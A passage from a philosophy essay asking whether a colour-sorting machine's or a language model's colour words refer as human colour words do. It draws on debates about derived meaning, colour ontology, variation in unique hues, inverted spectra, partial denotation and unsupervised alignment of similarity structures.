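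Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a model responds only to the statistics of text. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and give the same outputs. This doesn't clearly refute Lederman and Mahowald, because speakers of English* would understand both the training text and the outputs. Externalists can also accept that identical outputs differ in meaning when they have different origins.

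The sorter's printed "red" can easily have derivative reference, since it is a copy of the word its engineers typed. But the printout also classifies a new chip, and nobody has made a statement about that chip for the sorter to copy. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a very precise thermometer, which can show a temperature that nobody has thought about. The reading seems to refer to that temperature because the maker intended each number on the display to refer to the corresponding temperature. The sorter's engineers similarly intended a printed "red" to describe whichever chip was in front of the camera.

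This also explains why rolling the colour-name die next to a chip doesn't classify the chip. Nobody intends the roll to describe it. If the staff decided to use the die for this purpose, a roll of "red" would describe the chip as red, though the description would usually be wrong. On this view, training makes the sorter reliable but has no effect on what its label refers to.

### Names that nobody has used before

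Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a serious problem for bibliotechnism. They asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used it for him in the training text, the model's output can't have inherited that reference from the text.

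They expect models to manage a second task that makes the problem clearer. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names the parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

If the names refer derivatively, the human intentions they depend on must come from somewhere else. One possible source is the people who rate a model's answers during later training, but Lederman and Mahowald think models without such training also produce meaningful text. They also doubt that designers' intentions are enough. One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. The person who writes the prompt might supply the intention, but a random process could have generated the same prompt.

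They find readers' intentions the most promising source of meaning, although this option risks making too many things meaningful. Suppose frogs evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and made it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

This problem doesn't arise for the ordinary sorter, because its engineers gave it a fixed list of names. But they could build one that groups chips by their camera readings and invents a name for each group. In daylight it might print "velm" for chips P and T, which give it identical readings, but not for Q, which looks exactly like P to people. The staff couldn't learn to recognise velm chips by eye. They could agree to use "velm" for any chip the machine puts in that group, but then the machine could never misapply the word. They could instead use it for any chip that would give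 those readings in daylight, and then the machine could make mistakes under a failing lamp. On the present view, "velm" doesn't refer to either set of chips until people adopt one of these uses. On a functional or structural view, the machine's training or internal states might already have given the word a meaning.

### What sameness of reference amounts to

On this view, if the engineers and staff use the ordinary sorter's printed "red" as the English word, it refers to whatever the English word refers to, regardless of how many sensors the camera has. The sorter's ability to distinguish things affects only how far people should trust it.

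Its identical readings for P and T are like those of a thermometer marked in whole degrees, which may show the same number in two rooms with slightly different temperatures. Its mistake about orange chip O under the lamp is more like that of an old air thermometer, whose liquid moves with air pressure as well as temperature, so that it gives the wrong temperature when a storm passes. The thermometer's marks still refer to temperature, not to some mixture of temperature and pressure, because the maker put a temperature scale on it. If he had put a pressure scale on an identical tube, for use in a room kept at constant temperature, those marks would refer to pressure.

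Different people can also use the same printout in different ways. A technician who knows the sorter's rule might use the printout to check whether the red reading is more than twice the green one. When the sorter prints "red" for O, the technician gets a correct answer and the staff get a wrong one. The label then has no single reference, unless the designers' intentions take priority over the readers'. But the designers can't fix the reference privately. If they gave "red" an unusual sense without telling the staff, they would be in much the same position as Sita using "boot" for part of a car in Toronto.

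The printout may still mean something apart from anyone's use of it, the way smoke means fire. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald consider whether a model's text has natural meaning, but they can't find a good candidate for what it would indicate. For the sorter's printout, there is an obvious candidate, the ratio between its camera readings. But natural meaning, like information as Dretske defined it, doesn't allow for error, so it can't explain why the printout for O is a mistake.

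### Whether the machine needs intentions, and whether it could have them

Stone and Stojnić reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise. They imagine someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by accident. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", yet her sentence is about rats and is false. They argue that a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it selected an item with the right causal history, whatever the speaker intended. They think chatbots' words meet this condition. They compare chatbots to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

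They treat "Marion Starlight" the same way. They think that if a friend gave that description while thinking of Paul Barras, whose history he had misremembered, his text would still be about Robespierre. If so, we can explain how the name refers without supposing that ChatGPT had Robespierre in mind.

A person who says "rats" by mistake still intends to speak English, so slips of the tongue show only that a speaker needn't intend each particular word, not that something with no intentions can produce meaningful words. The chess example is also compatible with derived meaning, since programmers intended the outputs to be moves. Stone and Stojnić describe derived meaning as the usual explanation for automatic signs at railway stations, and argue that it fails for chatbots because no designer decided what each sentence should convey. The sorter is much more like the station sign, because its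 engineers decided what each name on its list should convey.

Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, suggests that both sides are partly right. She thinks human words get their meaning from the language itself and from speakers' beliefs and intentions, whereas a model's words get theirs only from the language. This makes a model's meaning different from a person's, but not an illusion.

Others dispute the second premise. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well. How well it does so depends on how accurate the resulting predictions are, how many situations they cover and how easy they are to derive. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if this is right, there is evidence that language models have such states, and a model could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen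 and Dever now go further and treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent that knows and wants things.

This reply doesn't work for the sorter. We can predict every "red" it prints from the rule about its red and green readings, so attributing beliefs about colour to it wouldn't explain anything more. Lederman and Mahowald say much the same about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, whose behaviour they think is better explained by treating it as a lookup table. A language model that named the same chips from photographs might therefore refer to red by itself while the sorter referred to it only through people, even if their answers were identical.

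The staff may not care about this difference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from outputs with no meaning of their own. Readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, and so give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and gets the answer that a bat can, sensibly takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the other reading would be useless to them.

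In the invented week with the failing lamp, 200 of the 220 chips labelled "red" were red. A warehouse manager needs this figure, and it is the same whether the label on its own refers to red, refers to it only through the staff, or doesn't refer at all. But it counts as a success rate only because the staff want red chips.

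## Whether seeing colours differently changes what a colour word refers to

The sorter and people can each distinguish some chips that the other can't. The four views first disagree about whether this gives the sorter's label a different reference from the English word. People differ from one another in similar ways, and philosophers of colour have long argued over what those differences mean. Some people can't make distinctions that others can, and people with normal vision disagree about which light looks pure green. Philosophers also imagine people who make all the same distinctions but have different colour experiences.

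What a colour word refers to depends partly on what colours are. Byrne and Hilbert defend reflectance physicalism, which holds that a colour is a type of surface reflectance. They speak of types because things with different reflectances can have the same colour. Dispositional accounts define colours by their effects. On such a view, according to *Novel Colours and the Content of Experience* (2003), it is essential to red that red things look red to normal perceivers in normal conditions. Jonathan Cohen defends relationalism, which holds that a colour is a relation between an object, a perceiver and the circumstances. He doesn't treat any one group of perceivers as the standard, so a surface can be pure green for one person and bluish green for another at the same time.

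### Missing distinctions

About one man in twelve of European descent has a red-green colour deficiency. In the more severe forms, the M cones or the L cones are missing or don't work. The green chip reflects 10, 60, 20 and 10 per cent of the light in the four bands, and a red chip might reflect 25, 15, 30 and 70 per cent. With the invented cone weights from the earlier calculation, both chips give an S response of 90 and an L response of 190. Only the M response differs, at 220 for the green chip and 105 for the red one, so a man with no M cones can't tell them apart in that light.

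Suppose he calls both chips "red". On reflectance physicalism, his word refers to the same type of reflectance as everyone else's, and he is wrong about the green chip. Byrne and Hilbert compare colour to temperature. A thermostat can detect that a room is below 65°F only if someone has set the dial correctly, but the room's temperature doesn't depend on the dial. Similarly, a person may need three kinds of cone to detect red reliably, but it doesn't follow that whether something is red depends on those cones.

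A dispositional account leads to the same conclusion if "normal perceivers" means people with ordinary colour vision. The green chip doesn't look red to them, so it isn't red. The man's word then refers to a property he can't always detect, much as "beech" still refers to beeches when the speaker can't recognise them.

Relationalism allows the two chips to share a colour for him but not for other people. This doesn't settle what his word refers to, because a relationalist can say that "red" in a conversation means red for the perceivers who matter there. In a paint shop those are mostly customers with ordinary vision, so if he advises them that the chips are the same colour, he is mistaken. If he is choosing paint for a room that only he will see, he may be right.

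His position in the community matters to all these answers. He can ask other people which chip is green, and he usually accepts their correction. If everyone in a community lacked M cones, nobody could correct him by looking. Their word for the red chip would probably cover the green one too, and a physicalist could say that it referred to a broader type of reflectance. So an inability to see a distinction can affect what a word refers to when all its speakers share that inability, even if it doesn't when only a few do.

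People with milder deficiencies have three kinds of cone, but one kind has an unusual sensitivity. They miss some distinctions that most people make but can separate some pairs that look the same to most people. In this respect, the sorter resembles them more than it resembles the man without M cones.

Allen (2010), in *Locating the Unique Hues*, warns against treating colour deficiency and variation among people with normal vision as a single problem. Their causes are very different, so the right answer for one may be wrong for the other.

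### Where people see pure green

Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but some greens look neither bluish nor yellowish. Colour scientists call a pure shade like this a unique hue, and they usually recognise four: red, yellow, green and blue. An experimenter can find unique green by changing the wavelength of a light until an observer sees no blue or yellow in it.

Allen reports that some people can repeat their choice to within 2 nanometres, and that one person's choices generally span no more than 10. Choices vary much more between people. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reports a 1968 experiment with 50 observers. Five located unique green at 490 nm, eleven at 500, fifteen at 503, twelve at 507, five at 513 and two at 517. Green light looks bluer at shorter wavelengths and yellower at longer ones, so light at 503 nm, the most common choice, should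 look slightly yellowish to 16 of the observers and slightly bluish to 19.

Later studies found wider ranges. Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000), in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, tested 51 observers with moderately strong colours on a screen. They give each colour's dominant wavelength, roughly the single wavelength of light that would match the colour when mixed with white. Kuehni (2004), in *Variability in Unique Hue Selection*, compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers in all. The table shows these ranges and those from a 1990 study by Schefrin and Werner, which Allen discusses.

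| Study | Unique blue (nm) | Unique green (nm) | Unique yellow (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schefrin and Werner, single-wavelength lights | 465–495 | 488–536 | 568–589 |
| Webster and colleagues, screen colours | 465–486 | 491–562 | 570–580 |
| Kuehni, pooled studies with single-wavelength lights | 458–495 | 490–555 | 544–594 |

In two of the rows, the ranges for blue and green overlap, so a light that one person calls pure green could be pure blue to another. Webster and colleagues found that a person's choice for one hue didn't predict their choices for the others, so the differences don't come from some people seeing the whole spectrum shifted in one direction.

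Allen thinks these figures exaggerate the disagreement. Between about 510 and 555 nm, people are relatively poor at telling hues apart, so a large difference in wavelength may look small. In the green part of the spectrum, one Munsell step covers about 9 nm, compared with 2.8 nm in the yellow. Schefrin and Werner's observers were aged 13 to 74, and the lens of the eye becomes less clear with age. When Kuehni used Munsell chips, the range for blue shrank to 475–481 nm and no longer overlapped with green. But green still ran from 488 to 555 nm, so using everyday surfaces doesn't remove the variation.

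The task may add to the disagreement. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, Logvinenko and Geithner asked 173 inexperienced observers to pick out every coloured paper with a unique hue. Only 55 chose exactly four papers, and the others chose anywhere from none to nine. The researchers blame the ambiguous instruction to look for a hue that can't be reduced to others. Some observers may therefore disagree about what "unique hue" means rather than about how the papers look.

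### The puzzle of true blue

The philosopher Michael Tye turned this variation into a puzzle. John and Jane both pass the standard tests of colour vision and look at the same chip in the same light. The chip looks "true blue" to John, meaning blue with no trace of another colour, but it looks blue tinged with green to Jane. In *True Colors*, Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin set out the possible answers: both see the chip's colour correctly, only one does, or neither does.

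Tye thinks they can't both be right, because nothing can be both pure blue and greenish blue. He also finds it implausible that no normal perceiver sees the chip correctly. This leaves him with the answer that one is right and the other wrong, although it seems arbitrary to favour either. Relationalists accept much of this but think that both are right. In Hansen's version, their argument runs roughly as follows:

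1. Two normal observers make apparently incompatible judgements about the colour of the same thing.
2. There is no good reason to count one judgement as correct and the other as incorrect.
3. It is implausible that both are incorrect.
4. So both are correct, and they don't really contradict each other.

The relationalist explains the fourth step by saying that the chip is pure blue for John and greenish blue for Jane.

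Tye rejects the second step and considers two explanations of how one of two normal people could be wrong. The first is that a person can pass the standard tests even if their colour vision doesn't work exactly as it evolved to, so either John's or Jane's may be slightly defective. Tye has doubts about this, because colour vision evolved under many kinds of lighting and against many backgrounds. He prefers the second explanation, that colour vision evolved to detect broad colours such as blue, and we can't reliably detect narrow ones such as pure blue. On this view, John and Jane are both right that the chip is blue, and one of them is also right about the exact shade, though we may never know which.

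Cohen and colleagues reply that people disagree about broad colours too. They cite *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling* (Malkoc, Kay and Webster, 2005), in which students chose one of eight colour names for each of 24 hues. Each of seven hues was called blue by at least one student, but 80 per cent of the students agreed on only two of them. In another task, some students chose a colour as the best example of orange that others chose as the best example of red.

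Tye answered that someone who sees red where another person sees orange need not be wrong. If orange is reddish and yellowish, she sees that the surface is reddish and merely misses that it is yellowish. In *The Truth about “The Truth about True Blue”* (2007), Cohen and his co-authors object that she then fails to detect orange reliably, contrary to Tye's claim that normal perceivers reliably detect the broad colours.

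Byrne and Hilbert deny that there is a puzzle. In *Truest blue* (2007), they suppose that the chip is pure blue, so Jane misperceives it and John is right because the chip has the colour he sees. Cohen and colleagues reply that this explains what being right consists in, but not why John, rather than Jane, meets that condition. *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* argues that someone who thinks colours are objective should conclude instead that pure hues don't exist.

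Allen's defence of objective colours is more modest. He thinks they are compatible with a few errors that are nobody's fault, and that only widespread disagreement would be a serious problem. People who disagree about whether a chip is red or orange usually agree that it is reddish. This is a reasonable defence of the view that people mostly see colours correctly, but it leaves open which chips "red" applies to.

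Reflectance physicalism implies that John and Jane use "pure blue" to refer to the same property and that one of them applies the term wrongly. On relationalism, if each is talking about how the chip looks to them, both say something true, but about different relations. A dispositional account has more trouble because John and Jane are both normal perceivers. If a pure blue chip must look pure blue to every normal perceiver, this chip isn't pure blue, and perhaps nothing is. If it only has to look pure blue to some normal perceivers, this chip is both pure blue and greenish blue.

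The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente proposes a way for both speakers to be right about objective properties. As Hansen explains, he compares colour words with "hot". If one person counts water as hot from 35°C and another from 40°C, they can give different answers about whether water at 35°C is hot and both be right, because they set different standards on the same scale. Similarly, one speaker may use "pure green" for light between 490 and 510 nm and another for light between 500 and 520 nm. Their eyes help explain why their standards differ, but both speakers are talking only about the light.

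Hansen originally objected that people can also disagree about which of two lights is greener, whereas nobody can correctly deny that 40°C is hotter than 35°C. Even two people who agree that 500 nm is pure green may disagree about whether 490 or 510 nm is closer to it. He now thinks this objection has an answer. "Greener" may combine two scales, one from green to blue and one from green to yellow, and people may weight them differently. Similarly, people can disagree about which of two large men is bigger if they put different emphasis on height and mass. If people do weight the two colour scales differently, John and Jane might use "green" for somewhat different properties even though neither person's word refers to anything about their own experience.

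### The same distinctions with different experiences

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men would still call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers the same way. Locke thought the difference in experience wouldn't confuse their ideas or the names, so on his account it wouldn't make either man's words false.

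The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* points out that a simple swap of this kind would be detectable in otherwise normal people. The strongest yellows are lighter than the strongest blues, so someone whose experiences of the two were swapped would judge the strongest colours she called "blue" lighter than those she called "yellow". People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would be unable to distinguish some bluish reds that other people can tell apart. Philosophers who want an undetectable inversion therefore often imagine creatures whose colours are arranged more symmetrically. Some argue that no possible arrangement is symmetrical enough.

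Suppose tomatoes look to a speaker called Invert the way grass looks to other people, and nobody can detect the difference. If "red" refers to a type of reflectance that speakers pick out together, her word refers to the same thing as theirs. But Byrne and Hilbert also describe red as the property that tomatoes appear to have. If tomatoes appear green to Invert, her statement that they are red is true but her experience is mistaken. Many physicalists would deny that her experience could differ in this way, because they think what an experience is like depends on what it represents.

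On a dispositional account, the answer depends on what "looks red" means. If it means producing the kind of experience tomatoes produce in most people, then tomatoes are red because of their effect on those people, and Invert is an exception. If half the population were inverted, it would be unclear whose experience should count. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum* (Schoettle, 2009) avoids this problem by defending an older view, on which calling something blue only classifies it as the same colour as other blue things. Invert classifies things as everyone else does, so she says the same thing as they do when she calls something blue.

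The philosopher Ned Block used a different example, in "Inverted Earth" (1990), to show that a word's reference can change while experience stays the same. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow and grass is red, but the inhabitants call the sky "blue" and grass "green". Scientists fit a sleeping traveller from Earth with lenses that swap the colours, then take her there. When she wakes up, the sky looks as it always has, because the lenses cancel the difference. She says "The sky is blue", and on her first day this is false, since she is still speaking the English she learned on Earth. After many years among the inhabitants, she uses "blue" as they do, for yellow things, so the same sentence is now true, even though the sky still looks the same to her.

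Ross's *Spectrum Inversion* describes another of Block's cases, which works in the opposite direction. Surgeons swap a person's experiences of red and green. At first strawberries seem to her to have turned green. After some years she has learned to call them "red" again without effort, and according to Block her beliefs about them are again beliefs about red. Later she forgets the surgery and how strawberries used to look. She talks about red things exactly as she did before the surgery, although they still look to her the way green things once did.

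These cases suggest that a colour word's reference doesn't depend on the kind of experience that accompanies it. Someone who ties the content of colour experience to evolution, as Tye does, could say that the traveller's experience still wrongly represents the sky as blue. Even then, her word "blue" could come to refer to yellow through years of use with the inhabitants. A more serious objection is that each speaker uses a colour word for whatever property her experience represents. On that view, the traveller would keep saying something false about the sky however long she stayed. This seems hard to accept once she has learned to follow every correction the inhabitants give her.

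### Ten chips between blue and green

Speakers can also agree about most of a word's uses and differ only on borderline cases. Suppose we number ten colour chips from 1, which is clearly blue, to 10, which is clearly green. John and Jane order them the same way. Jane calls chips 1 to 4 "blue" and the rest "green", while John calls chips 1 to 6 "blue" and the rest "green", so they disagree only about chips 5 and 6.

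On one view, "green" has a single reference and someone has made a mistake. If the boundary lies between chips 5 and 6, Jane is wrong about 5 and John is wrong about 6, so each has named nine of the ten chips correctly. If it lies between 4 and 5, Jane is right about all ten and John about eight. This view needs something to fix the boundary, and reflectance physicalism doesn't do so by itself, because there is a type of reflectance for each possible boundary. Byrne and Hilbert say that their theory is about the properties things appear to have, not about how people use colour words. They compare the everyday word "food", which people apply to an indigestible cooking oil but not to vitamin tablets. A defender of the single-reference view could say that the community's use of "green" fixes an exact boundary that nobody knows.

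Another possible verdict is that Jane's "green" applies to chips 5 to 10 and John's to chips 7 to 10, so both have named all ten correctly. This fits Gómez-Torrente's comparison with "hot", and we don't have to say that one of two people with normal vision is wrong. But it also means that they don't disagree when Jane says that chip 5 is green and John says that it isn't. If such small differences always changed what the word applies to, hardly any two speakers would mean the same by "green", and John couldn't simply pass on Jane's order for green paint.

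The philosopher Hartry Field's idea of partial denotation gives a third answer. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), he asked what Isaac Newton had referred to by "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes a body's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. Some of what Newton said about mass is true only of rest mass, and some is true only of relativistic mass. Field argued that nothing made the word refer to one rather than the other, so it partially denoted each. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate reference, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

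Suppose "green" partially denotes two properties, one that chips 5 to 10 have and one that only chips 7 to 10 have, and "blue" covers the remaining chips in each case. Then "Chip 8 is green" is true, "Chip 2 is green" is false, and "Chip 5 is green" is neither. "Chip 5 is blue or green" and "If chip 5 is green, chip 6 is green" are still true, because each holds with either boundary.

| Verdict | Jane: "Chip 5 is green" | John: "Chip 5 is blue" | True statements out of ten |
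|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, with the boundary between 5 and 6 | False | True | Jane 9, John 9 |
| Two overlapping extensions | True | True | Jane 10, John 10 |
| Partial denotation | Neither | Neither | Jane 8, John 8 |

Partial denotation seems the best account of chips 5 and 6 if other English speakers also put the boundary in different places around them and nothing in their practice settles which boundary is correct. Not every disagreement is indeterminate, though. If someone calls chip 3 "green" and no ordinary boundary would count it as green, her statement is false whichever candidate the word refers to. The man without M cones makes the same kind of mistake when he calls a clearly green chip "red".

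Experiments can partly settle how far such indeterminacy extends. Malkoc and colleagues found that students' choices for blue-green covered about 27 degrees of a hue circle, compared with 59 for the best blue and 44 for the best green. By this measure, people agree more about where the two categories meet than about the best example of either. But the researchers caution that the comparison depends on the colour space. In one designed so that equal distances look equally different, the range for blue-green was much larger.

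### Speakers without human eyes

The conclusion that a colour word has one reference but is sometimes misapplied also holds for the sorter's label if something other than the sorter's own distinctions fixes what the label refers to. This assumption is part of both the usage view and the view of reference through people. The sorter can't separate P from T, but in daylight it easily separates the red and green chips that look the same to the man without M cones, with red-to-green ratios of 3.6 and 0.35. If his missing distinctions don't prevent "red" from referring to red, the sorter's don't either.

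The sorter's label and the human word would apply to different but overlapping sets of things if the sorter's own responses fixed what its label refers to, as some versions of the response view imply. Relationalism supports this only if the sorter counts as a perceiver. On this view, a chip is red for a person partly because of how it looks to her, and presumably nothing looks any way to the sorter. A relationalist would have to let some other response, such as a camera reading, take the place of looking red. On a dispositional account, the sorter's responses don't help define the colours, because it isn't one of the normal perceivers whose experiences define them.

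Block's cases don't settle whether the sorter needs experience to refer. The traveller and the surgical patient have colour experiences throughout, so the cases show at most that the kind of experience doesn't matter to reference. Extending that conclusion to a machine with no experience assumes that referring to a colour doesn't require any.

Partial denotation applies to the sorter if its training and use leave open more than one candidate for what its label refers to. The label might partially denote both red and having a red reading more than twice the green one. Printing "red" for P in daylight is then correct, because P has both properties, and printing it in daylight for a clearly green chip, which has neither, would be an error. Orange chip O under the failing lamp has only the second property, so printing "red" for it is neither correct nor mistaken. But if the staff treat that printout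 as a fault and have the engineers retrain the sorter, this is a reason to drop the camera reading as a candidate and say that the label refers to red alone.

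## Whether similarity structure alone can pair machine colours with human ones

If a machine's label means the same as a human word because they have the same place in two similar structures, we should be able to pair them using only the distances between colours, without knowing in advance which colour is which. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks couldn't test this, because the researchers already knew the pairing.

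### Six hues on a circle

Suppose red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1 in a person's similarity structure, and a machine's structure has the same shape. In each, neighbouring hues are 1 apart, hues two places apart are about 1.73 apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. We know all the distances, but not which hue each of the machine's six points represents.

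The correct pairing makes all fifteen distances agree. So does turning the machine's circle by one place, or flipping it over about the line from red to green:

| Person's hue | Machine's hue after the turn | Machine's hue after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Orange | Red |
| Orange | Yellow | Purple |
| Yellow | Green | Blue |
| Green | Blue | Green |
| Blue | Purple | Yellow |
| Purple | Red | Orange |

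After the turn, for example, the person's red and yellow are paired with the machine's orange and green, which are also 1.73 apart. Of the 720 ways to pair the hues, 12 preserve every distance: six turns (counting the one that leaves the circle as it was) and six flips. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 for all twelve. If we picked one of the twelve at random, we would get one hue in six right on average, no better than guessing without any distances.

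A little outside information solves the problem. If we know that the machine's red matches the human red, only the correct pairing and the flip in the table remain. If we also know that orange matches orange, only the correct pairing is left.

Uneven spacing around the circle can also single out the correct pairing. If orange were 40 degrees from red in both structures instead of 60, it would be about 0.68 from red and 1.29 from yellow, and only the correct pairing would preserve every distance.

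### How symmetrical human colour space is

In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the psychologist Stephen Palmer examines how symmetrical human colour space is by asking how one person's colour experiences could differ from another's without the difference showing in anything they say or do. If people could report only which colours look alike, any turn or flip of the colour circle would go unnoticed. But people also agree that some hues are pure and others are mixtures. Someone who saw the rainbow in reverse would experience pure red when looking at things everyone calls purple. She would therefore pick out a purple as a pure hue, and other people would notice. Only eight turns and flips match pure hues with pure hues, including the one that changes nothing.

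Lightness rules out more of these changes, since it would reveal a swap of blue and yellow unless black and white were swapped too. Palmer concludes that three changes might still escape detection: swapping red with green, swapping blue with yellow and black with white, or making all three swaps together. He finds the red-green swap the most plausible. Some people are expected to inherit the genes for both forms of red-green colour blindness, which would put the L pigment in their M cones and the M pigment in their L cones. They would tell colours apart normally, but he thinks they would experience red and green in reverse.

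Colour vocabulary may also break this symmetry. English has the basic terms "orange", "purple" and "pink" for mixtures of red with yellow, blue and white, but none for mixtures of green with those three colours. Palmer thinks such categories might be relevant, but a comparison that used them would no longer rely on similarity alone.

Palmer writes about experience, but the same near-symmetries are also a problem for pairing a machine's colours with a person's. Because the symmetries are only approximate, accurate distances between colours could in principle rule out the wrong pairings, but with noisy distances a wrong pairing might fit about as well as the right one.

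*Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) replies to Palmer that the asymmetries in colour space depend on how our visual systems happen to be built. This is also a problem for the view that structure determines reference. If human colour space had been perfectly symmetrical, the distances between colours couldn't have distinguished red from green, but people could presumably still have learned one word for the colour of tomatoes and another for the colour of grass.

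### Newman's objection

Even if a structure has no symmetries, we may learn little from it about the things that have that structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised this objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if a collection has enough members, we can define relations among them that have any structure we like. So if we know only that some relations among the things have a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are.

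For example, we could assign each of six keys in the warehouse to one of the six hues, and define the "distance" between two keys as the distance between their hues. The keys would then have exactly the structure of the hue circle. But the key we assigned to red wouldn't mean red, and we could just as easily have assigned it to blue.

The usual reply is that only relations that exist independently of our definitions should count, such as how similar a person finds two colours. This excludes the keys, but not every unwanted case. On a clock face, the marks for 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are equally spaced around a circle, and the distances between them don't depend on our definitions. They fit the six hues perfectly, yet "2 o'clock" doesn't refer to orange. To exclude the clock, we have to say that one set of distances is between colours and the other is between positions, which we can't learn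 from the distances alone.

*The scrambling theorem* (2006) offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of a person's colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. If the proof is sound, the asymmetries that Palmer describes may make a scrambling detectable in actual people, but they don't make it logically impossible.

A defender of the structural view could add relations to things outside colour space. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, holds that the nature of colour experience depends on such relations. Red is the colour of blood and ripe tomatoes, for instance, and no other colour has quite the same associations. With more relations, fewer wrong pairings would fit. But the problem returns if "blood" and "tomato" are only positions in a larger structure. If they instead refer to blood and tomatoes because of people's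 contact with those things, then the pairing depends partly on that contact and not only on structure.

### Rotated colour codes

Early studies of colour in language models supplied some or all of the pairing between words and colours. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-trained models' vectors for single-word colour terms with colour chips in LAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly reflect how different colours look. They found significant agreement between the two structures, which was stronger on average for warm colours than for cool ones. The agreement was also better than in a control where they shuffled which word went with which chip. This shows that the structures are alike when each word is paired with the right chip, but not that anyone could find the right chip from the distances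 alone.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could apply its knowledge of colour words to a new arrangement of colours. They used several sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all trained only on text. Each prompt listed 63 colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen as numbers from 0 to 255, so red is (255, 0, 0). Six of the examples were primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from a single region, such as the shades of red. The model then had to name the colour for a code outside that region, such as the code for navy blue.

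A model might match colour names to codes by remembering lists from the web. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole set of 367 colours in RGB space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that each name went with a different code but the distances between the named colours stayed the same. They also tried assigning the names to codes at random, which scrambled the distances. After a rotation, a model that only remembered the original codes should fail, but one that knew how the colour words were related, and could work out their new positions from the examples, should do about as well as before.

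GPT-3's first answer was correct 23 per cent of the time with the original codes, 21 per cent with rotated codes and 11 per cent with random ones. At least one of its first three answers was correct 34, 36 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. The GPT-2 models' first answers were correct at most 11 per cent of the time. The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Stricter scoring gave lower figures but the same pattern.

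The rotation therefore tests whether a model relies on relations among colours or on remembered codes, and GPT-3's similar scores with original and rotated codes suggest that it relied mostly on relations. But it couldn't have found the pairing from relations alone, because the distances were the same before and after the rotation. Only the examples could show it which codes went with which names. "Red" named different sets of codes in different prompts although its place among the colour words hadn't changed, so if the word had a reference in these prompts, its place in the structure didn't determine it.

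### Pairing colours without examples

Unsupervised alignment uses no examples. A common method is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which starts with a table of distances for each structure. With 93 colours, the first table, D, has 93 rows and 93 columns, and the entry Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j. The second table, D′, does the same for the other structure. A third table, the transport plan Γ, gives the strength with which each colour in one structure is paired with each colour in the other. These strengths work like probabilities. The method looks for the plan that minimises

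Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum covers every choice of colours i and j from the first structure and k and l from the second. If the plan pairs i with k and j with l, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l. The formula penalises the plan by the square of the difference. The smallest possible total is called the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, and it is 0 if the structures fit perfectly.

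A perfect fit can still pair the wrong things, as the paint chips P, Q and T show. People see P and Q as the same colour, while the camera records P and T as the same. With each set of distances scaled from 0 to 1, people's P and Q are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from T, while the camera's P and T are at distance 0 from each other and 1 from Q. Pairing each chip with itself gives a total mismatch of 4/9, or about 0.44. Pairing people's T with the camera's Q, and people's P and Q with the camera's P and T, gives a total of 0. The method therefore selects the second pairing, which gets at most one of the three chips right.

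With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, far too many to try. The usual search starts from a random plan and improves it in small steps, but it can get stuck on a plan that no small step improves, even though a better one exists. Researchers therefore run the search many times and keep the plan with the lowest total. They check which colours it paired only after they have chosen it. The matching rate is the percentage of colours in one structure whose strongest partner in the other is the same colour.

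### Ninety-three colours

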